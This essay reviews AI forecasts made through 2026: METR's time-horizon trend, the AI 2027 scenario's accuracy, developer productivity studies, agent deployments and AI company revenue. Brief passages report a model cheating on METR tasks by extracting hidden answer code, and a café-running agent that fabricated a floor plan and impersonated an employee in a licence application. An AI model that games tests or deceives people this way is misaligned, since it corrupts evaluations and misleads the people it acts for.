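1. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays people to try, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
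2. It runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as above, to the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Even among tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time.

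If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its value after a time *t* is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D},$$

where *H*₀ is today's horizon and *D* is the doubling time. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line. METR compared it with a linear trend and a hyperbolic one (which speeds up until it shoots to infinity) for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

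The formula needs only two numbers. *H*₀ comes from the latest measurement. The doubling time, *D*, depends on which past models the forecaster includes, and errors in it compound. Halving *D* squares the yearly growth factor, so the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if *D* is seven months and by nearly 11 if *D* is three and a half months.

### Which years should the line cover?

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Her later review of the forecast, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives three doubling times she could have used. The table shows the horizons each one predicts, starting from five hours on November 24, 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The one-year figures are hers, and those for February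 and May apply the same formula to shorter periods.

| Data behind the doubling time | Doubling time | February 2026 | May 2026 | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days (7 months) | 6 hours | 9 hours | 16 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 118 days | 8 hours | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 8 hours | 15 hours | 54 hours |
| METR's measurement | | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours | |

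In the first row, a year contains 365/212 = 1.72 doublings, and 5 × 2^1.72 is about 16. A year contains 3.09 doublings in the second row and 3.43 in the third.

Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from a rule of thumb for the long-run trend, two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. Two of the three extrapolations in the table lie above her 80th percentile, so her range was narrower than the spread of results from reasonable choices of data. She later noticed that she had counted from the start of January instead of from the model's release. Adding the missing month raises the three extrapolations for the end of 2026 to about 19, 53 and 68 hours, a small change compared with the gap between the first row and the other two.

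METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February, then corrected this to about 12 in early March after finding a mistake in its modelling. By then Cotra, who had since joined METR, called her forecast "much too conservative". Her new guess was that agents would exceed 100 hours on this type of task by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 in late December requires just over three doublings in eleven months, or one about every three and a half months. Her revision therefore amounts to extending the 2025 pace from the new measurement.

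She concluded that she should have used the trend from the previous year instead of the previous seven years. METR's 2026 measurements support this, since all three trend lines ran below them and the line based on the shortest period came closest. The support is weak because the May figure comes from a single very strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the measurement for Opus 4.6 was uncertain enough to be consistent with all three lines.

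A short window also contains few record-setting models, so a single release can change the slope a lot. In August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for that year was about 135 days. By the end of the year, with more models on the chart, it was 3.5 months, or about 107 days. Starting from five hours, the first rate gives 33 hours after a year and the second gives 54.

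Greenblatt's post also shows that forecasts of a speed-up can fail. Earlier that year he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a bit over two hours.

Estimates of the doubling time differ even for the period since 2024. The 118-day figure comes from METR's original paper. When METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more long tasks and newer models, it got 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. With a doubling time of 89 days, a five-hour horizon would grow to 86 hours in a year. The 89-day estimate predates the March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models and so should lengthen the doubling time somewhat.

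Choosing a window means guessing whether the causes of progress have changed. There is some evidence that they have, at least at one company. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5 after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A line fitted to Anthropic's models from before that month would have been much too flat.

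METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, the trend may keep steepening as the models improve. Outsiders can't check the reasoning well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. In that case, the future slope depends more on how long budgets can keep growing. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its trend a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

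### The panel's forecast was almost the old trend

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made its forecasts of METR's 80% horizon between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

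These numbers are very close to the long-run trend. December 31 was 255 days away, and with a doubling time of 212 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.45 hours by then. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. With a doubling time of 118 days, the horizon would have reached 6.7 hours. The panelists may have reasoned in other ways, but their medians imply that the acceleration since 2024 would not last.

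On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year. The panel had forecast a single doubling for the rest of the year, and it came within three weeks with this one release.

The panel's longer-range forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes about 1.2 doublings, or roughly one every three years. At the long-run pace, the horizon would go from the May reading to eight hours by about February 2027.

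### Why the newest readings are unreliable

METR can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if it has tasks that the model fails. Planned Obsolescence counts 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and solved four every time. Because there were so few failures, METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 118 days, that range covers about 14 months of progress.

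Twelve hours was about twice the reading for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, so the chart seemed to show a dramatic acceleration. Lee (2026) warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this could be a statistical artifact, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

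Results for the most capable models also depend on which tasks are in the set. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR (2026) left these tasks out in a check published in March, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40% because of its high scores on RE-Bench. METR thought those scores were legitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. Only five of the 19 longest tasks have times from people who did them, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. METR thinks this noise inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Its rough correction would lower them by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. However, METR's average counts only the people who succeeded, and those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts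 into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same reanalysis, posted on November 29, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, but the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. Their faster times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, so METR would be underestimating the newest models and the speed of progress.

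So the doubling time is more robust than the horizons, at least once someone has chosen which period to fit. This does little to help people who forecast the horizon itself, because their questions resolve according to the number METR publishes.

Cheating causes the largest swings in horizon estimates. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored such runs. That is a factor of 24, or about a year and a half of progress at 118 days per doubling. METR considered none of these values reliable,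 and judged on other grounds that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A forecast of "the longest horizon METR reports by December" is therefore partly a forecast of how METR will score agents. A question writer in January 2026 would have needed to specify how the question resolves if METR publishes a range, attaches a warning or replaces its tasks.

### METR's newer tests

By September METR was using a different kind of test. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks over ten business days to judge how much it might speed up AI research. One task was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

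On November 20, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against the idea that the trend had ended when METR ran out of hard tasks.

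Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend line through coding tasks would not have shown either weakness.

### The line for one kind of task does not fit another

Depending on the type of task, agents can do much better or much worse than a trend line predicts, and the difference can be much larger than a year of progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when a software project is easy and inexpensive to check and needs few new ideas. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. On such projects an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad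 decision seldom ruins the result. Greenblatt argues that this makes each doubling easier than the one before, which would mean that the exponential formula underestimates progress on these tasks.

Cotra argues that very long projects usually break down into shorter pieces that several people or agents can do in parallel. An agent that can reliably handle two weeks of work might therefore make progress on a project of almost any size, and its horizon in hours would become much less useful as a measure of what it can do. She doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

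Agents' time horizons are far shorter on everyday research work than in METR's measurements. Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task lengths on how long a skilled newcomer takes. Somebody who knows the project may be several times faster, so the same job counts as a longer task on METR's scale.

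Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the trend. That seems to depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If one fits a logistic curve to each month's two figures, as METR does with its own data, and takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

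This calculation is rough, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it shows how two forecasters could look at the same agents over the same seven months, and one could report rapid growth while the other reported very little. METR found that its 50% and 80% horizons rise together. A forecaster who assumed the same of OpenAI's research tasks would probably have expected OpenAI to have far more reliable agents by October than it did.

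## Did agents do the work that was predicted for them?

Agents that write software did roughly what well-informed forecasters expected in 2025, and more than many expected in 2026. Agents for everyday computer tasks attracted few users, and people who expected agents to take over whole jobs within months were wrong. The evidence is less clear than it is for benchmarks, because nobody publishes a score for "joining the workforce" and many of the assessments come from forecasters and companies judging their own claims.

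### AI 2027's first year

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. It is not a median forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, but many of the specifics were individually unlikely. The timing matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

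The scenario's main prediction about agents was that by mid-2025, companies would advertise them as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people would use them. Meanwhile, specialized agents would begin to transform coding and research, though less visibly.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded both parts of the forecast as correct. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but the product did not attract many users. Usage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew more than tenfold in three months that summer. A single forecast of success or failure for all agents would have been half wrong.

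Some details were less accurate. The scenario suggested that people would make especially heavy use of coding agents through Slack or Teams, but they didn't. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas its authors now estimate zero to two months.

Most of the numerical predictions overestimated the speed of progress. SWE-bench Verified scores were about ten points lower than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

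Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model. But the published chart contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the real horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. It seems fairer to grade the steeper curve, because that is the one readers saw in 2025.

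### What "65% of the pace" means

To combine such results, the authors estimate a "pace of progress" multiplier for each prediction. A multiplier of 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. If progress that takes six months in the scenario actually takes nine, the multiplier is 6/9, or about 0.67. The overall multiplier in February was roughly 0.65.

The authors also use the multiplier to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end from December 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then push the end back by about another year and the start by rather less, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The forecast assumes that events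 will keep following the scenario's path, only later.

The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging within categories first, which is a sensible way to keep these seven from dominating, gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Not all of the increase reflects faster AI progress, because they had also removed old predictions, including the SWE-bench forecast, on which progress had been very slow.

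They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had already reported that coding agents were improving faster than they expected. They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and American AI companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario describes. The largest error was in how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors used.

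### The disputed 17%

The most important component of the scenario is AI software R&D uplift, which is how much faster AI software improves with AI's help than with human researchers alone. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of that year, and its continued growth produces superintelligence. If uplift stays low in reality, accurate predictions about data centers don't make that outcome much more likely.

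The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-center construction, while the authors' own estimate for uplift was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% was misleading because they had overestimated uplift at the start.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the authors believed that uplift was 1.2 in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 by early 2026, a gain of 0.30. They later decide that it was actually 1.0 at the start and is now 1.25. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from the original starting point, or 17% of the expected gain, but by 0.25 from the corrected one, or 83%. The authors were too optimistic about the level of uplift, but much less so about its growth.

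That answers the complaint about speed, but the error remains because a lower level still puts reality behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools.

### Developers who expected a speed-up

METR published that trial in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

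METR also collected forecasts of how much AI would cut the time the developers needed. The developers expected a cut of 24%, economists 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, they believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

Every group got the direction wrong. Unlike the errors in the previous sections, this one involved tools that already existed when people made their forecasts, so nobody had to predict a new model. The developers misjudged the tools' effect even after weeks of using them.

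METR's trial covered few people and an unusual setting. A developer who has worked on a project for years has less to gain from an assistant that has never seen it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found a productivity gain of 26% in software development, and smaller gains on tasks that require deeper reasoning. The website AI Prophecy Index cites METR's result in assessing a forecast that AI will raise researchers' productivity by 50% to 200% before it reaches general human-level ability. The trial cannot settle that forecast, because it tested only the tools of early 2025 and the forecast has no date.

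METR's later work suggests the opposite, though less clearly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that METR found AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In an April 2026 survey, they estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate the effect but points out that a constant bias would not explain such rapid growth. His own estimate for August was a factor of two.

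METR's trial is a reason to be careful with this argument, because its participants thought they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower. Self-reports can therefore mistake a slowdown for a speedup. If the bias grows as people hand over more work and watch less of it, self-reports will also overstate growth. Faster coding also speeds up research by a smaller factor, since researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

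### From behind the scenario to ahead of it

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted.

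Less than three months earlier, they had used their own model to forecast a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

If METR is right, the scenario's slowest component has become one of its fastest, and the forecasters who lowered their estimates after the developer trial went too far. But METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard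 to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Another objection, from a commenter on Second Thoughts, is that *AI 2027* contains two stories, and getting the first right is little evidence for the second. In the first, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. The blog's author similarly argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect complications make much the same predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland disagreed, and expects careful observers to see plenty of evidence before then. Anthropic's redactions matter so much because uplift is the obvious place to look for that evidence.

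### Executives and sceptics

Executives' forecasts got more publicity than those in *AI 2027* but were less precise. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

For programmers, agents began to do something like the predicted work just in time, in late 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5 and says tens of thousands of programmers reached the same conclusion that December.

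That fits the part about joining the workforce, if delegating a software project to an agent counts. It does not show that the output of companies in general had changed by December. Altman also wrote that this "may" happen, so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved him wrong.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". *2025 in AI predictions* used September as the deadline and graded the claim "false in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. Even at Anthropic, Claude was writing about 80% of merged code in mid-2026, according to the company.

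Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code, but he expected it far too soon, at least for the software industry as a whole. Whose code he meant, and what counts as AI writing it, are still debatable. If a programmer decides what to build, rejects the AI's first two attempts and accepts the third, every line counts as the AI's. Anthropic says its staff now ship eight times as much code as they did 18 months earlier, but Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research and that extra code brings diminishing returns.

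The sceptics' forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, partly because they were more cautious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about a list of tasks, and he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this as correct, since AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but not four of the tasks. Marcus also expected agents to remain unreliable except possibly in very narrow uses. Whether he was right depends on whether coding counts as a very narrow use.

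Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, predicted in January 2025 that agents would again disappoint most of the people excited about them. He made exceptions for coding and research assistants, which he thought already worked. At the end of the year he judged himself half right. The all-purpose assistant had not arrived, but agents that use tools over many steps had become very useful. His exceptions were the best part of the forecast. *AI 2027* makes the same distinction between general assistants and coding and research agents, although Willison disagrees with it about almost everything that comes later.

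Optimists had some successes in 2026. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, had predicted that models would work autonomously for eight-hour days by the middle of the year. In May, METR measured one model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at least twice the length he predicted, but its 80% horizon was well short of eight hours. Schrittwieser gave no success rate, so his forecast can look too cautious by the first measure or much too ambitious by the second.

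### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On September 6, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People would still set the research priorities.

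OpenAI both wrote this definition and took the measurements. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that, by OpenAI's figures, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of this length. If people still had to intervene in half of the successes, agents completed fewer than one in five tasks without help. OpenAI had changed its method by then, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. These tasks take a working day at most, whereas the definition refers to a few days.

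OpenAI's claim could still be true, since human interns need help too. Some failures happened because researchers assigned ambiguous or impossible tasks or because the agents' tools broke, so Naam adjusts the success rates upwards. He also praises OpenAI for publishing month-by-month data, which no AI company had done in such detail before. But the word "intern" suggests more independence than the figures show, and a forecaster who had bet against the goal would have good reason to ask for an outside judge.

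Using the same data, Naam calculates that the original curve in *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* based the curve on tasks like METR's and warned that real work might be quite different, but it apparently did not predict a gap this large.

### Why coding went faster than everything else

Agents can test their own code, and AI companies use the same kind of automatic check in training. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Companies have also concentrated on coding because they want to automate their own research and because programmers are expensive. Mathematics offers similar checks, and forecasters have underestimated progress there too. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reconsiders her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top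 mathematics journal that year. By August she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection the result was more ambiguous.

AI performance on well-specified office tasks has improved almost as fast. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has tasks from 44 professions, written by experienced professionals. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human experts about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer over the leading model's less than 5% of the time. The graders had changed from people to AI systems, which might favor AI answers. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had still preferred the human work, so at least some of the improvement is real.

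Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what needs doing. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The best results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Agents tend to keep the machine running without working out how to make the most money. On AA-Briefcase, a new test in which agents get a month's work in fields such as product management, the best model completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

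Agents have also had modest results on real projects. The AI Village, in which several models work on goals like fundraising and organizing events, raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing. Newer ones keep track better but spend too much time planning.

The company Andon Labs came closest to testing agents on a whole job when it put them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application, impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol license, and ordered 120 eggs even though the café can't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to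 $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the agent's losses don't prove that it is a worse manager than a person. The results still fell far short of some forecasts. In 2025 one enthusiast on social media predicted that within six months Manus, a general-purpose agent, would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this as false.

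It is unclear whether agents are catching up on this kind of work. Wiblin argues that they have improved from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but that no existing test can show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is growing or shrinking. If the café and the shop started making a profit in competition with human managers, he would take that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

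## How well have revenue, prices and open models been forecast?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Even those who expected fast technical progress guessed too low, and at times so did the companies themselves. Predictions that open models would catch up with particular closed ones have been more accurate. (A model is open if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that others can run it.) Forecasts of falling prices came true for some prices but not for others.

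### Why the 2025 revenue forecast was half the result

In AI Digest's survey, the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also enter a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that only 57.7% of the 111 valid ranges for revenue contained it, the lowest share for any of the survey's seven numerical questions. For the five benchmarks, the share was between 70% and 87%.

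Part of the error came from the starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualized revenue, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024. By December OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, so the right starting figure was roughly $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected too little growth. Many of those who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.75.

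| Starting figure | Growth of 2 times | Growth of 3 times | Growth of 4.75 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.1 billion | $22.3 billion |
| $6.4 billion | $12.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $30.4 billion |

Correcting only the starting figure gives at most $19.2 billion, and correcting only the growth gives $22.3 billion. Neither error alone would have produced a miss this large, at least for people who accepted the $4.7 billion as accurate.

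It is less clear how much of the error came from the starting figure and how much from the growth rate. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which is more growth than the written explanations suggest. If respondents thought $4.7 billion was the December 2024 figure, the two errors were about equally large, because the true starting figure was 1.36 times the one they used and true growth was 1.40 times what they assumed. But some may have noticed that the figure was from August. Growth of 2.5 times a year over the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025 also turns $4.7 billion into $16 billion. Respondents who reasoned that way would have correctly put December 2024 at $6.4 billion, and their whole error would have come from the growth rate.

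Confusion between annualized revenue and the year's total revenue probably explains little of the forecasting error. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two the total. Ajeya Cotra did misread the question as asking for the total, and the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to her forecast of $17 billion. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that this doesn't excuse her, because she must have got her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure. The same multiple applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion.

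Metaculus asked its own users the same question (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2024), and 13 forecasters estimated $29.9 billion. They could revise their forecasts until December 31, 2025, so their accuracy doesn't show that they would have been more accurate than the survey's respondents when forecasting a year ahead.

### Forecasts that assumed a slowdown

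Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. Epoch AI (2026) describes a path on which AI revenue growth slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% to 30% of a mature technology company. OpenAI's plans showed a similar slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), the company expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and then growth by factors of 2.3, 2 and 1.6 over the next three years, which implies about $96 billion in 2028. Even this slowing growth was extraordinary, since no company had ever gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years.

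Two forecasts from the same organization show how much revenue forecasts depend on the assumed slowdown in growth. In May 2025 FutureSearch (2025) predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. This two-year forecast implied that revenue would roughly double each year from $8 billion. For *AI 2027*, which it had helped to write, FutureSearch (2025) described how OpenAI could reach $100 billion by the same date. Revenue was roughly tripling each year at the time, and tripling every year from $7 billion in early 2025 gives slightly more than $100 billion.

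By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's revenue was close to $50 billion. It had grown about 3.4-fold a year and passed the cautious forecast's median nine months early. So far, extending the trend has been more accurate than assuming a slowdown.

The growth was uneven, though. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and about $25 billion in June 2026. It then doubled by the end of September and stayed flat through November. A forecaster with the right annual growth rate could still have been badly wrong about any particular month.

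Anthropic's growth was also uneven. Its revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and to nearly $17 billion in the third. Revenue therefore grew about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration may be temporary and that it began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many more customers. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern earlier. GPT-3 earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The weaker figures from autumn 2026 fit this explanation, although one or two quarters of data can't confirm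 it.

### AI 2027's revenue and valuation markers

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about $20 billion, a figure Fortune (2026) attributes to the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. The forecast was much closer than the survey's median, but the scenario came out in April 2025, when more recent data was available and the period left to predict was shorter.

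The AI Futures Project did worse on valuations, which rose later than it had predicted. In its scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. The group considers both numbers decent indicators of the value AI provides in the real world.

In the latest figures, revenue is ahead of the scenario and valuation is behind it. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* reports a figure of $81 billion for October 31 from Anthropic's regulatory filing. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

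| | Annualized revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | $55 billion | scenario |
| Anthropic, October 31 | $81 billion | company filing |
| OpenAI, end of September | close to $50 billion | finance chief, on the record |
| OpenAI, end of November | $50 billion | unnamed sources |

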